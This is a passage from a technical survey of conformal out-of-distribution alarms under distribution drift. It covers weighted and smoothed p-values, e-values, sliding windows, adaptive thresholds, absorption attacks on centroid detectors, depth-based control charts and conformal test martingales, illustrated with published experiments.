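Capping every weight at 10 means that an input's own weight cannot keep its p-value above 10/1,009, or about 0.01, when the calibration weights still add up to 999. The cap also causes more false alarms for inliers that have become more than ten times as common.

In *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) pool the calibration and new inputs and use the 5th and 95th percentiles of their weights as limits. They replace any weight outside that range with the nearest limit. This works only if OOD inputs are rare. If OOD inputs make up more than 5% of the pool and have the largest weights, the upper limit is the weight of an OOD input.

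#### A restricted class of shifts

If the operator assumes that only the mix of driving hours has changed, the weights depend only on the time of day, which the car's clock supplies. A washed-out frame at dusk then gets the same weight as any other image at dusk, so its unusual appearance no longer keeps it from being flagged.

The assumption fails if images taken at the same hour have also changed, for example because five o'clock is darker in December than in August. Pournaderi calls this change leakage. For an alarm, leakage is the average total variation distance between the old and new inlier score distributions at the same hour, and it raises the false-alarm rate by at most that amount. The operator again needs some trusted new inliers to measure it.

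### Choosing alerts from a whole batch

Weighting can destroy the positive dependence between p-values that justifies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

Without weights, raising a calibration score can only raise the p-values of new inputs. With weights, suppose a calibration input scores above new input A but below new input B. Its weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of A's p-value, but only in the denominator of B's. Replacing it with a heavier input that has the same score raises A's p-value and lowers B's. The finite-sample guarantee of Benjamini–Hochberg no longer applies, although Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the procedure may still work well in practice and may control the FDR asymptotically.

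Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès developed weighted conformalized selection to restore it. The procedure follows the same pattern as the conditional calibration used with integrative p-values. With m new inputs and a target FDR of α, it has four steps:

1. Compute the weighted p-value pⱼ of every new input j.
2. For each j, find the count Rⱼ as in conditional calibration, with the p-value of j set to zero. The temporary p-value of every other new input is now a share of weight: pool j with the calibration inputs and take the share that scores at least as high.
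3. Make j a candidate if pⱼ ≤ αRⱼ/m.
4. Draw a random number ξ between 0 and 1. Find the largest k for which at least k candidates have ξRⱼ ≤ k, and flag those candidates.

Rⱼ again does not depend on which member of the pool is the new input, so by the validity proof for single p-values, an inlier j becomes a candidate with probability at most αRⱼ/m. If the final list has at least Rⱼ entries, a false alert for j adds at most 1/Rⱼ to the false share. Each input then contributes at most α/m on average, and all m inputs together at most α.

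The fourth step, pruning, deals with lists that turn out shorter than Rⱼ. Suppose four candidates have counts of 3, 3, 4 and 6, and the procedure multiplies each count by the same random number ξ. With ξ = 0.5, the products are 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 3, and the procedure flags all four candidates. With ξ = 0.7, the products are 2.1, 2.1, 2.8 and 4.2, and it flags three. A deterministic version sets ξ = 1 and flags none of these candidates. The operator can also draw a separate ξ for each candidate. In both random versions, repeating the analysis on the same data can produce different alerts.

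Huo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency*, use the same select-and-prune design without weights. They prove that the procedure flags the same inputs as Benjamini–Hochberg if the score treats the calibration inputs and all the new inputs symmetrically. An ordinary split-conformal alarm therefore doesn't need the extra steps.

### Discrete, randomised and smoothed p-values

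Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that if an input's own share of the total weight exceeds kα/m, the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off for flagging k of m inputs, even the most extreme score isn't enough to flag it at that cut-off.

Randomising the p-value, as Adams and colleagues do to break ties, removes the minimum. The weighted version multiplies the weights of the new input and any tied calibration inputs by a random number between 0 and 1. If the new input scores above all calibration inputs and has 0.09 of the total weight, its p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 0.09. An alarm set at 1% then flags it only one time in nine, however extreme it is.

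Hennhöfer and Preisach propose replacing the weighted count with a smooth curve. They centre a small Gaussian bump on every calibration score, scale it by that input's weight, and use the area to the right of the new score as its p-value:

p̂(x) = 1 − Σ (wᵢ / Σ wₖ) · Φ( (s(x) − sᵢ) / h )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and h is the width of the bumps, chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation. The formula doesn't include the new input's own weight, so a large weight no longer prevents an alert. OOD inputs in the batch can still distort the weights of calibration inputs that resemble them.

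The smoothed p-value has no finite-sample guarantee. Hennhöfer and Preisach prove that it becomes valid as the calibration set grows, if the estimated weights converge to the true ones and h shrinks at a suitable rate. For an input that scores above every calibration input, the p-value depends mainly on the shape and width of the bumps, because there are no calibration data that far out. If the true tail of inlier scores is longer than the smoothed tail, the p-value will be too small.

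#### Power on nine small datasets

Hennhöfer and Preisach compared the three kinds of p-value on nine public datasets, each split at random 20 times. About 5% of the test inputs were anomalies, and the target FDR was 10%. They applied Benjamini–Hochberg to the unweighted p-values and weighted conformalized selection, with one shared ξ, to the weighted ones. The table gives the average percentage of anomalies found, first without weights and then with them.

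| Dataset | Reference inputs | Discrete | Randomised | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 106 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 10 | 50 / 42 |
| Ionosphere | 112 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 8 | 30 / 14 |
| WDBC | 178 | 28 / 0 | 44 / 9 | 39 / 35 |
| Breast Cancer | 222 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 4 | 35 / 27 |
| Vowels | 703 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 1 | 12 / 12 |
| Cardio | 827 | 4 / 2 | 7 / 3 | 9 / 9 |
| Musk | 1,482 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
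| Satellite | 2,199 | 26 / 25 | 27 / 26 | 29 / 28 |
| Mammography | 5,461 | 5 / 4 | 7 / 4 | 9 / 8 |

Weighting never increased average power. The smoothed version lost less power than the randomised one on most of the smaller datasets, and on the larger datasets the differences were small. Power also depended on the pruning method. For randomised, weighted p-values on WBC, it was 10% when pruning used one shared random number, 8% when it used separate ones and under 2% with deterministic pruning.

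Weighting did not cause the zeros for discrete p-values on WBC. With 106 reference inputs and 56 test inputs, Benjamini–Hochberg flags either at least six inputs or none, and each test set had only about three anomalies. The loss in detection from weighting is clearer on WDBC, where discrete p-values found 28% of anomalies without weights and none with them.

Because the splits were random, there was no drift between the reference and test inliers, and the correct weight for every inlier was 1. The study therefore measures what an operator loses by weighting when it isn't needed, and it cannot show any benefit. Anomalies were the only systematic difference between the reference and test data, so the classifier could learn nothing else except noise.

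The way the weights were estimated may have exaggerated the loss. Hennhöfer and Preisach trained random forests to separate the reference and test inputs, then computed weights for those same inputs. Random forests partly memorise their training data, so they may have classified even test inliers as test inputs and given them large weights. Hennhöfer and Preisach averaged over many forests and limited extreme weights, which would have reduced this effect but not necessarily removed it.

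The choice of detectors is another weakness. For each split, the experiment picked the best of six detectors using labelled anomalies, which many operators don't have. In their later paper on the nonconform software, Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that conformal guarantees don't apply to two of the six, COPOD and ECOD, because their scores don't come from a fixed function after training. One of these two was chosen in 11 of the 20 splits on WDBC, 18 on Cardio and all 20 on Mammography.

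The average FDR of the smoothed, weighted p-values was 7.8% on WBC and at most 11.2% on any dataset. With so few splits and anomalies, this is weak evidence of FDR control. The study's criterion allows for random variation, so an average of up to about 19% on WBC would have counted as valid.

#### An experiment with a real shift

Hennhöfer and colleagues created drift among inliers in an experiment with the Shuttle data and an isolation forest. They accepted or rejected inliers at random, with a probability that depended on their position along the direction in which the inliers vary most, which shifted the test inliers along that direction. They then applied weighted conformalized selection at a target FDR of 10%, with equal weights, with weights from a logistic classifier, and with the true weights.

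They report that weighting restored FDR control. This result supports the method in a favourable case, where the old data overlap with the new and the shift follows a single direction. A new camera that changes hundreds of features would be a much harder test.

### E-values from all the reference data

An e-value is another measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, with larger values giving stronger evidence that an input is OOD. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null is true. By Markov's inequality, an inlier therefore has an e-value of 1/α or more with probability at most α. The e-BH procedure flags the k inputs with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all k e-values are at least m/(αk). It controls the FDR however the e-values depend on each other, so it needs no random pruning.

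Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, construct e-values without splitting the reference data. In the simplest version, they pool the reference and new inputs and fit one score to the pool without identifying which inputs are new. Statistical depth meets this condition, and a robust depth would limit the influence of OOD inputs in the pool.

For drifted inliers with a known density ratio, let W be the total weight of the reference inputs and new input j, and let T be a threshold on the score. The e-value is zero if j scores below T. Otherwise it is

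eⱼ = W / ( wⱼ + total weight of reference inputs that score at least T )

To see why an inlier's e-value averages at most 1, suppose T doesn't depend on which member of the pool is new. If the members at or above T have a combined weight of A, an inlier is one of them with probability A/W, and in that case its e-value is W/A, so the average is exactly 1. Lee and colleagues choose T from the data and prove that the average still doesn't exceed 1.

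A large weight wⱼ on an input limits its e-value too, because eⱼ cannot exceed W/wⱼ. OOD inputs in the new batch therefore remain a problem if the operator learns the weights from that batch. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the ratio is known, which they consider realistic when the reference data were selected based on recorded characteristics.

Plain e-values often have less power than p-values, so Lee and colleagues also use conditional calibration to increase the e-values. For each new input, they compute how the procedure would have behaved if another member of the pool had been the new input. They then raise the e-value as far as the limit on its average allows. The resulting procedure flags every input that plain e-BH flags, and sometimes more.

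They tested the weighted method in simulations with 150 reference inputs, 30 measurements, and 50 or 200 new inputs, of which 20% or 40% were outliers. The method had substantially more power than earlier weighted e-value methods that split the reference data. Benjamini–Hochberg on weighted p-values had even more power in some settings, but it has no FDR guarantee. The drift was mild (by the formula above, the effective sample size was about 90% of the reference set), and the method used the true weights.

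Lee and colleagues also applied their approach to prompts for language models. Each trial had 2,000 harmless reference prompts and 100 new ones, 20 of them malicious. They combined embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from three models with four isolation forests, which gave 12 scores. For each new prompt, the method ranked the scores and averaged the best three. It generally found more malicious prompts than methods that split the reference data, even when those methods used whichever score was best in hindsight.

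The paper motivates its weighted version with a realistic example, in which harmless prompts collected from selected people differ from those general users write. But the prompt experiment drew its harmless reference and test prompts from the same collection, so it had no drift and used no weights.

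## Refreshing the reference data and the threshold

Density-ratio weights require the operator to estimate how the inputs have changed. Other methods follow the drift without modelling it, by replacing old reference data with recent inputs or by adjusting the threshold as the alarm runs. The recent inputs come from the stream that the alarm is screening, so they may include faults and attacks. Once these enter the reference data, similar inputs start to look normal. This problem, called absorption, can affect every method below.

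### Sliding windows and recency weights

A sliding window uses the scores of the last n inputs as the calibration set. *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (2017) does this while keeping the fitting data fixed, and gives a guarantee for exchangeable streams. Barber and colleagues prove a theorem that also covers drifting streams, both for windows and for recency weights, which gradually reduce the influence of older inputs.

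The operator chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each past input i, without looking at the data, and gives the new input weight 1. These fixed weights replace the density ratios in the weighted p-value.

Let vᵢ be input i's share of the total weight, which includes the new input's. Let TVᵢ be the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all the scores and their joint distribution after the new score and score i trade places. If the new input is an inlier,

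Pr( p(X) ≤ α ) ≤ α + Σ vᵢ · TVᵢ

The proof extends the counting argument for ordinary p-values:

1. Call an entry in the list of scores extreme if the entries that score at least as high, including itself, have a combined share of at most α. All the extreme entries together then have a share of at most α. The alarm flags the new input exactly when its entry is extreme.
2. Pick a position at random, with probability equal to its share, and swap its score with the new one. An extreme new score stays extreme after the move, because no past input outweighs the new one.
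3. If swaps didn't change the joint distribution, the chosen position would hold an extreme score with probability at most α. Swapping with input i can raise that probability by at most TVᵢ, and averaging over positions gives the bound.

For exchangeable data every TVᵢ is zero, so the weights do not harm validity. For independent data, TVᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of input i and the new input. (The factor of 2 arises because a swap puts two inputs in the wrong place.)

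Suppose the inputs are independent and their distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation per step. With equal weights and a window of 500, drift adds at most

(2/501) · 0.0001 · (1 + 2 + … + 500) = 0.05

to the false-alarm rate, so an alarm set at 5% flags at most 10% of inliers. In general, a window of n adds at most 0.0001 · n. A shorter window reduces this amount but makes the p-values coarser and the threshold noisier:

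| Window | Most that drift can add | Smallest p-value | Standard deviation of the realised rate at α = 5%, without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 point | 0.0099 | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 5 points | 0.0020 | 1.0 point |
| 2,000 | 20 points | 0.0005 | 0.5 points |

The bound is a worst case. If the score is Gaussian and its mean rises steadily at this speed, a window of 500 gives a false-alarm rate of about 5.7%, well below 10%.

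With recency weights, an input k steps back gets weight ρᵏ. For ρ = 0.99, the value Barber and colleagues used, the same drift adds at most 2 percentage points, and the effective sample size is about 199. A plain window of 200 inputs has nearly the same bound and sample size, but its smallest possible p-value is half as large. After an abrupt change, the weights adapt faster at first. Once 100 new inputs have arrived, old data can add up to 37 points with the weights and 50 with the window. After 200, the window contains no old data, but with the weights, old data can still add up to 13 points.

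On the Australian electricity records, 14.8% of transfers had fallen outside ranges meant to miss 10%. Recency weights lowered the figure to 11.0%. Fitting the prediction model with recency weights as well lowered it to 10.7% and narrowed the average range by 13%. The operator of an alarm can similarly refresh only the calibration scores or also refit the depth function, which in split calibration requires a separate set of recent inputs.

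### What a window absorbs

The theorem assumes nothing about drift, but it bounds the false-alarm rate only for new inputs that resemble those in the window. If the window contains faults, these inputs include new faults.

Suppose a camera defect starts to spoil 30% of images, and the spoiled images score higher than all normal ones. With a window of 500 and α = 0.05, the alarm flags the first 25 spoiled images, which arrive within about 83 frames. After that, the window contains enough spoiled images for some new ones to pass. Once the new mixture fills the window, the alarm flags about one spoiled image in six and no normal ones.

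Excluding flagged inputs from the window raises the false-alarm rate, just as deleting the highest scorers from a fixed calibration set does, but the effect compounds with each refresh. If the operator replaces the whole calibration set with accepted inputs ten times, an alarm set at 5% will flag about 43% of inliers, even without drift. To avoid this, someone has to identify the inliers among the flagged inputs and return them to the window.

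### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error level instead of the weights on past data. Their method predicts a range for an unknown number, such as a stock's volatility the next day, and then observes the true value. Let errₜ be 1 if the value at step t fell outside its range and 0 otherwise. The method computes the next range at the error level

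αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ)

An error lowers the level, which widens the next range, and a success raises it slightly. A larger step size γ follows drift faster but makes the ranges less stable. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. After T steps,

| share of errors − α | ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for every sequence of data, including one that an adversary picks. If αₜ drops below 0, the range becomes infinite, so the next step cannot be an error and the level rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the range is empty, so an error is certain and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Summing the first t updates shows that γ times the difference between the number of errors and tα equals α₁ − αₜ₊₁, which is bounded. With α = α₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the share of errors after 10,000 steps is within 1.9 percentage points of 5%.

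An OOD alarm without labels never learns whether an alert was an error. The operator can put the alerts themselves into the update rule, setting errₜ to 1 whenever p(x) ≤ αₜ, but the theorem then controls the share of all inputs that the alarm flags. If 30% of inputs become OOD, a 5% target still flags about 5% of the stream:

0.7 · false-alarm rate + 0.3 · power ≈ 0.05

The power is therefore at most about 17%. The false-alarm rate could be from 0 to about 7%, depending on how the scores of OOD inputs compare with those of inliers. The logged alert rate would stay at 5%, apart from a temporary rise.

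Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, calculates the size of that temporary rise in alerts for a closely related rule, which raises the score threshold by η(1 − α) after an alert and lowers it by ηα otherwise. If a fault permanently raises all scores by δ, the threshold eventually settles δ higher, and the fault causes about δ/η extra alerts in total. For example, with α = 0.05 and η = 0.05, a jump of 3 standard deviations produces about 60 extra alerts before the alert rate returns to 5%, if scores are measured in standard deviations.

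A gradual fault is harder to notice. If scores rise by c per input, the alert rate increases by c/η, as long as c is less than η(1 − α). A rise of 0.0005 per input changes the rate only from 5% to 6%, even though the scores are five standard deviations higher after 10,000 inputs. These results assume independent noise and a fault that adds the same amount to every score at a given time. Because each excess alert moves the threshold by η, the operator can see the accumulated change by plotting the threshold, but can't tell from the plot whether the cause is harmless.

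### When people check the alerts

If a person inspects every flagged input and records whether it was an inlier, the operator can set errₜ to 1 only for false alarms. An unflagged input can't be a false alarm, so the operator knows errₜ at every step. The argument of Gibbs and Candès then gives a one-sided guarantee that, with α₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the number of false alarms after T inputs exceeds 5% of T by at most 11.

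Correct alerts no longer push the cut-off down. If 30% of inputs are OOD and the score separates them perfectly from inliers, the cut-off rises until the alarm flags every OOD input and also raises false alarms on 5% of all inputs. People then have to inspect 35 of every 100 inputs. The false-alarm rate among inliers is 5/70, or about 7%, because the rule measures false alarms as a share of all inputs.

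*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) also estimates misses, by having people label a small random share of the inputs that the detector accepts. (The "false positives" in the title are these misses, OOD inputs that the detector accepts.) If the share is 2%, each miss found in the random checks represents 50 misses. For example, if people find 200 OOD inputs among the alerts and one in the random checks, the estimated miss rate is 50/250, or 20%, though an estimate based on a single find is very rough. The method chooses a threshold that keeps an upper confidence bound on the miss rate below the target, and the bound holds at all times simultaneously.

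*ASAT* (2025) updates the score as well as the threshold from such feedback. Its guarantee assumes that the experts label correctly and that the stream is stationary. To handle drift, the paper suggests adding a change detector and restarting the method whenever the detector finds a change.

### Restarting calibration after a detected change

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, analyse this kind of restart for prediction ranges. When the score comes from separate data, their method, DriftOCP, works as follows:

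1. Divide time into rounds of 3, 9, 27 and so on steps, with one threshold per round.
2. At each step, look at every stretch of the current round that ends at that step. If the number of errors in a stretch of L steps differs from αL by more than σ√L, declare drift and start again with a round of 3.
3. If a round ends without drift, use its scores to set the threshold for the next round.

In the experiments, σ was 4. With that value and α = 0.05, an unbroken run of errors triggers a restart after 18 steps. If drift raises the error rate to 42%, as the shift of two standard deviations did in the earlier Gaussian example, a restart takes about 120 steps. A rise to 13% takes about 2,500. Drift towards the centre that eliminates errors altogether takes 6,400, so the method is slowest to notice that an alarm has become too quiet. (The value of σ in the proof is much larger. In a round that starts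 at step 1,000, even an unbroken run of errors would have to last over 5,000 steps.)

Liang, Ren and Chen measure performance by regret, the sum over time of the expected absolute difference between α and the actual error probability given the past data. This criterion is stricter than the long-run average. An alarm that flagged everything on one day in twenty and nothing on other days would average exactly 5% without being able to detect anything, but its regret would be large.

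For T independent inputs with N abrupt changes, the regret of DriftOCP is at most of order √((N + 1)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. For gradual drift, it is at most of order √T + V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where V is the sum, over all pairs of successive steps, of the largest gap between their cumulative score distributions. Liang, Ren and Chen also prove that no method that sets thresholds from past scores can improve on these rates in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

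The sliding window helps explain the exponents. A window of length n has a sampling error of order 1/√n and a drift error of order εn, where ε is the drift per step. The two errors are equal when n = ε^(−2/3), and each is then ε^(1/3). For ε = 0.0001, the window is about 460 and the error about 0.046, again ignoring constants. Over T steps the errors add up to ε^(1/3) · T, which is V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) because V = εT.

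The simulations compared DriftOCP with adaptive conformal inference on four streams. The best step size for adaptive conformal inference differed between streams, and DriftOCP did about as well as that method with the best step size chosen in hindsight.

#### From prediction ranges to alarms

The regret bound depends only on the scores, which an alarm can compute without labels, so it also applies to an alarm on a stream of independent inliers. Consecutive video frames are not independent. An alarm on a car's camera would therefore need widely spaced frames or a different analysis.

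OOD inputs are a more serious obstacle. A prediction method should learn from a surprising value because it is still a genuine observation, but in an alarm that value may be the fault the operator wants to find. Suppose the camera breaks and every frame is faulty. The alarm flags 18 frames, declares drift and restarts. Three frames later, it sets a new threshold from faulty images alone. An unsupervised restart therefore makes a sudden fault count as normal sooner than a window of 500 would. When the alarm detects a change, a person should decide whether the new inputs are acceptable before it recalibrates.

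Fast adaptation can also prevent drift detection. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) studies drift detectors that accumulate a classifier's errors while the classifier adapts. When the error rate jumped by 0.5, the classifier adapted so quickly that in 62.6% of bootstrap replicates, the evidence never reached a threshold that met the false-alarm limit. Detectors that compare two time windows did better on one benchmark but raised repeated false alarms on noisy streams. An alarm that refreshes quickly could hide drift in the same way if the drift detector monitors only the alarm's refreshed output.

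### A patient attacker

An attacker can cause absorption deliberately by sending a series of slightly unusual inputs. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that flags any point farther than a distance r from the mean of its reference data. The attacker knows how the detector works, can add data, and wants the detector to accept a harmful point. The best strategy is to keep sending points that lie just inside the boundary, in the direction of the harmful point.

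In one version of the detector, each new point moves the mean 1/n of the way towards itself, so an attack point at the threshold, a distance r from the mean, shifts the mean by r/n. If n = 500 and the harmful point is 5r from the mean, the attacker has to move the mean by 4r, which takes 2,000 points. If the detector started with 500 points and kept every point, the attack would take about 27,000, because each new point would move the mean less than the one before. But the detector would also adapt more and more slowly to genuine drift.

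These figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. If the attacker controls only a share ν and the detector learns from all the genuine inputs, those inputs pull the mean back, and it settles after moving ν/(1 − ν) times r. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the mean by only about 0.05r, and moving it by 4r would require 80%. Kloft and Laskov also analyse a limit on false positives. As the mean moves away from genuine traffic, the detector flags more of it, so an operator who measures false alarms can stop the updates. Experiments with real web traffic and exploits supported their bounds. Such limits protect a service with many independent users better than a device whose inputs all come from one source.

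### Frozen references, vetting and robust depth

A slow fault can be indistinguishable from harmless drift, just as the sensor fault was indistinguishable from snow when both produced the same white patches. Atarmla calculates how fast such a fault can be. Suppose the operator tolerates harmless drift in the scores of up to v per input in either direction. A fault that raises scores by 2v per input, combined with harmless drift that lowers them by v per input, produces the same stream as harmless drift that raises them by v per input. Any rule that keeps its false-alarm rate at α under all tolerated drifts therefore detects this fault with probability at most α, however large the fault becomes.

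A frozen reference set limits the size of such hidden faults. The operator keeps the original data and requires approval once the scores have moved more than B in total from their original level. By the same argument, harmless drift in the opposite direction can still mask a slow fault of up to 2B. The limit allows harmless drift to offset at most B of a fault, so a fault larger than 2B still moves the scores by more than B. However, someone must review every harmless change larger than B, such as the arrival of winter.

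Delayed admission holds recent inputs back before they join the reference data. A bank could wait until customers have had time to report fraud, then remove the fraudulent payments. The delay doesn't help if the problem stays undiscovered until it ends, and it makes the reference data older. At a drift of 0.0001 per step, delaying a window of 500 inputs by another 500 raises the maximum contribution from drift from 5 to about 15 percentage points.

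Vetting has a similar drawback because it makes the reference data span more time. Suppose people check a random one in ten inputs and admit every confirmed inlier. Checking at random avoids the bias of admitting only inputs with low scores. But even if nearly all inputs are inliers, 100 vetted inputs span about 1,000 steps, so drift can add about 10 percentage points, compared with 1 point for an ordinary window of 100. If people check only one in a hundred, the bound reaches 100 points and no longer provides any guarantee.

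*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proposes Label-Trim, which makes better use of a limited number of checks. It limits the inspection of high scorers already recommended for contaminated calibration sets to a set number, such as the top 50. In the paper's experiments, this increased power, especially when the target false alarm rate was low, without raising false alarms above the target. Removing the highest scorers without inspection led to too many false alarms on the Shuttle data. The experiments used fixed reference sets, but an operator could apply the same check at each refresh. It should work well against points placed just inside the boundary, because those would have some of the highest scores.

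Robust depth limits the effect of contamination in the data used to fit the score. If attackers control 5% of a window and the rest is Gaussian, they can move the median along any direction by at most about 0.07 standard deviations, wherever they put their points. The shift does not accumulate as long as genuine inputs keep entering. Mozharovskyi and Valla's tests with up to 45% contamination support using projection depth for this purpose, although their training data were also fixed. The calibration set still needs vetting. Robust depth also does not prevent drift from a slowly fogging lens, which affects every image and so moves the median.

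## Watching a stream for a change in distribution

Methods for monitoring a stream add up weak evidence from many inputs. For example, a slowly fogging lens may never produce an image strange enough to trigger a single-input alarm, but if a few hundred images in a row are all slightly duller than usual, something has probably changed. The null hypothesis is that the stream's distribution has stayed the same, so an alarm indicates a change without identifying which inputs are OOD.

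### Depth ranks on a control chart

Regina Liu's control chart rule flags an input when its depth rank, which nearly equals its conformal p-value, is α or less. Her r chart plots these ranks over time. Her Q chart, meant for batches, plots the average of n consecutive ranks.

If the distribution has not changed and the depth function is known exactly, the ranks behave like independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that n such numbers add up to s or less is sⁿ/n!, as long as s is at most 1. For the Q chart to signal in a share α of normal batches, its limit must therefore be

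(n! · α)^(1/n) / n

This holds if α is at most 1/n!. Otherwise, the operator finds the limit numerically. With α = 0.05, the limit is 0.22 for batches of three and 0.29 for batches of five.

If every image after a change has a depth rank of 0.2, an r chart set at 5% never signals, but a Q chart with batches of three signals on every batch. Neither chart signals if the inputs drift towards the centre, because their ranks rise.

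### Control charts on network features

Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2023), in *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, ran both charts on features from a late layer of three classifiers. They compared Mahalanobis depth, simplicial depth, a robust halfspace depth that stays positive outside the convex hull, and both symmetric and asymmetric projection depth. The charts ranked each new input among reference inputs from its predicted class.

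In the main experiment, the network classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and its chosen layer had 16 features. The normal stream was the 10,000 test images, and the changed stream was 400 CIFAR-100 images of kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets. The table gives the percentage of images that the r chart flagged at α = 5%, first for the normal stream and then for the changed one.

| Reference images | Mahalanobis | Robust halfspace | Projection (symmetric) |
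|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 per class, most confident | 51 / 92 | 54 / 93 | 47 / 91 |
| 4,000 per class, most confident | 34 / 79 | 37 / 83 | 31 / 78 |
| 2,000 per class, random | 21 / 62 | 23 / 64 | 18 / 59 |
| 4,000 per class, random | 21 / 62 | 23 / 65 | 18 / 60 |
| 30,000, all classes pooled | 15 / 19 | 20 / 24 | 9 / 2 |

The choice of reference images mattered far more than the choice of depth. Every chart exceeded its 5% target. The charts flagged exactly 5% of the reference images, but ranking each image within its own sample guarantees this.

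The excess has several likely causes. The network had trained on the reference images, which tends to pull their features together. In the first two rows, the team also picked the images that the network had classified most confidently, which are more typical than average. The class-specific reference sets contained only correctly classified images, but the network misclassified nearly 10% of the test images, and the charts flagged about 92% of those. Some operators would welcome those alerts, but the charts with 4,000 confident reference images per class also flagged 25% to 32% of the correctly classified test images. Ranking against held-out images with the same predicted class, mistakes included, would bring the average rate down to 5%, but power would probably fall below the roughly 60% in the rows with random reference images.

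The Q charts had higher false alarm rates than the r charts. With 3,000 confident reference images per class, the r charts flagged 39% to 46% of normal images, while the Q charts flagged 54% to 59% of normal batches of three and 71% to 76% of normal batches of five. Averaging reduces random noise but leaves any persistent bias in the ranks, so a small calibration error is easier to mistake for a change. This problem affects every method that accumulates evidence.

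The other experiments gave mixed results. For a question classifier with 400 reference questions per class, the r charts flagged 62% to 69% of normal questions and 48% to 67% of questions from new categories, which is no better than chance. On sonar signals, some projection-depth charts flagged all 30 artificial outliers and none of the 38 normal signals, while charts based on simplicial depth flagged nothing. In a simulated example, 24% of one class's reference points had simplicial depth zero, so no rank could fall below 0.24.

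Malinovskaya and colleagues recommend asymmetric projection depth. In the simulated example with skewed features, it detected every changed input, while the symmetric version detected at most 14% of them. However, slow computation is an obstacle. With 3,000 reference points and 16 features, every depth except Mahalanobis usually took more than ten seconds per input, whereas a network can classify an image in under a tenth of a second.

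### Finding a change in recorded data

An engineer who already has a complete record can look for the date of a change by using depth ranks from both before and after it. Ramsay and Chenouri (2021), in *Robust multiple change-point detection for multivariate variability using data depth*, look for changes in how widely the data spread. They compute the depth of all N observations relative to the whole record and rank them from 1 (the most outlying) to N. If the spread increases at some point, later observations tend to have lower ranks. A cumulative sum, which Chenouri and colleagues had proposed for a single change, makes this visible:

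Z(m) = (1/√N) · Σ (Rᵢ − (N + 1)/2) / √((N² − 1)/12), summed over the first m observations

If the distribution does not change, the largest absolute value of Z exceeds about 1.36 in 5% of long records. If the first 500 of 1,000 observations have an average rank of 600, Z(500) is about 5.4.

Ramsay and Chenouri extend this to several changes. One of their algorithms looks for a single change in each of many random stretches of the record, and another chooses all the change points together, with a penalty for each additional one. They prove that both find the correct number and positions of the changes as the record grows, under mild assumptions that allow heavy tails.

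This method can't detect a pure rotation of the data. Suppose two measurements have a correlation of 0.8 before a change and −0.8 after it. In the pooled record, neither half is more central than the other, so the average rank stays the same. An r chart that uses only the old data as its reference could detect this change, because the average squared Mahalanobis distance from the old centre rises from 2 to about 9.

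### Why a fixed limit eventually raises a false alarm

An r chart has the same chance of a false alarm at every input. If the false-alarm rate is α and the inputs are independent, the chance of no false alarm in T inputs is (1 − α)^T, which approaches zero as T grows. The average wait until a false alarm, which engineers call the average run length, is 1/α inputs. With α = 0.0001 and 10,000 road signs a month, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% in the first month and more than 99.99% within a year.

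False alarms are acceptable when the alarm is for single inputs, because each one requires one inspection. They are a bigger problem when an alarm stops a fleet of cars or starts an expensive retraining.

The operator could lower α over time so that the false-alarm probabilities add up to 1%. But conformal p-values have a minimum, and once α fell below that minimum, the alarm could no longer go off. It would also miss a long run of moderately low p-values, which is the typical sign of gradual drift.

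### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, even if monitoring never stops. It treats the p-values as the outcomes of a game in which a bettor wagers that the stream has changed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the nonconformity score on separate data. For each new input t, compute the smoothed p-value pₜ, with a fresh random number to break ties and all earlier inputs as the calibration set.
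2. Before seeing pₜ, choose a bet bₜ. This can be any function that is never negative and averages 1 when its argument is uniform between 0 and 1.
3. Start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it by bₜ(pₜ) at every input.
4. Raise the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

If the stream is exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform. To see why, suppose we know the first t scores but not their order. The newest score is equally likely to be any of them, whatever the order of the others. The earlier p-values depend only on the order of those others, so they contain no information about pₜ. (As noted earlier, p-values from a fixed calibration set lack this independence.)

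Each bet is therefore fair. Whatever has happened so far, the bettor's expected wealth after the next input equals the current wealth, which is the definition of a martingale. Ville's inequality then states that

Pr( wealth ever reaches c ) ≤ 1/c

To prove this, suppose the bettor stops playing once their wealth reaches c. Stopping a fair game doesn't change its average outcome, so the average wealth at any later time is still 1. Because wealth is never negative, this average is at least c times the probability of having reached c, so that probability is at most 1/c. An alarm set at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off while the stream remains exchangeable.

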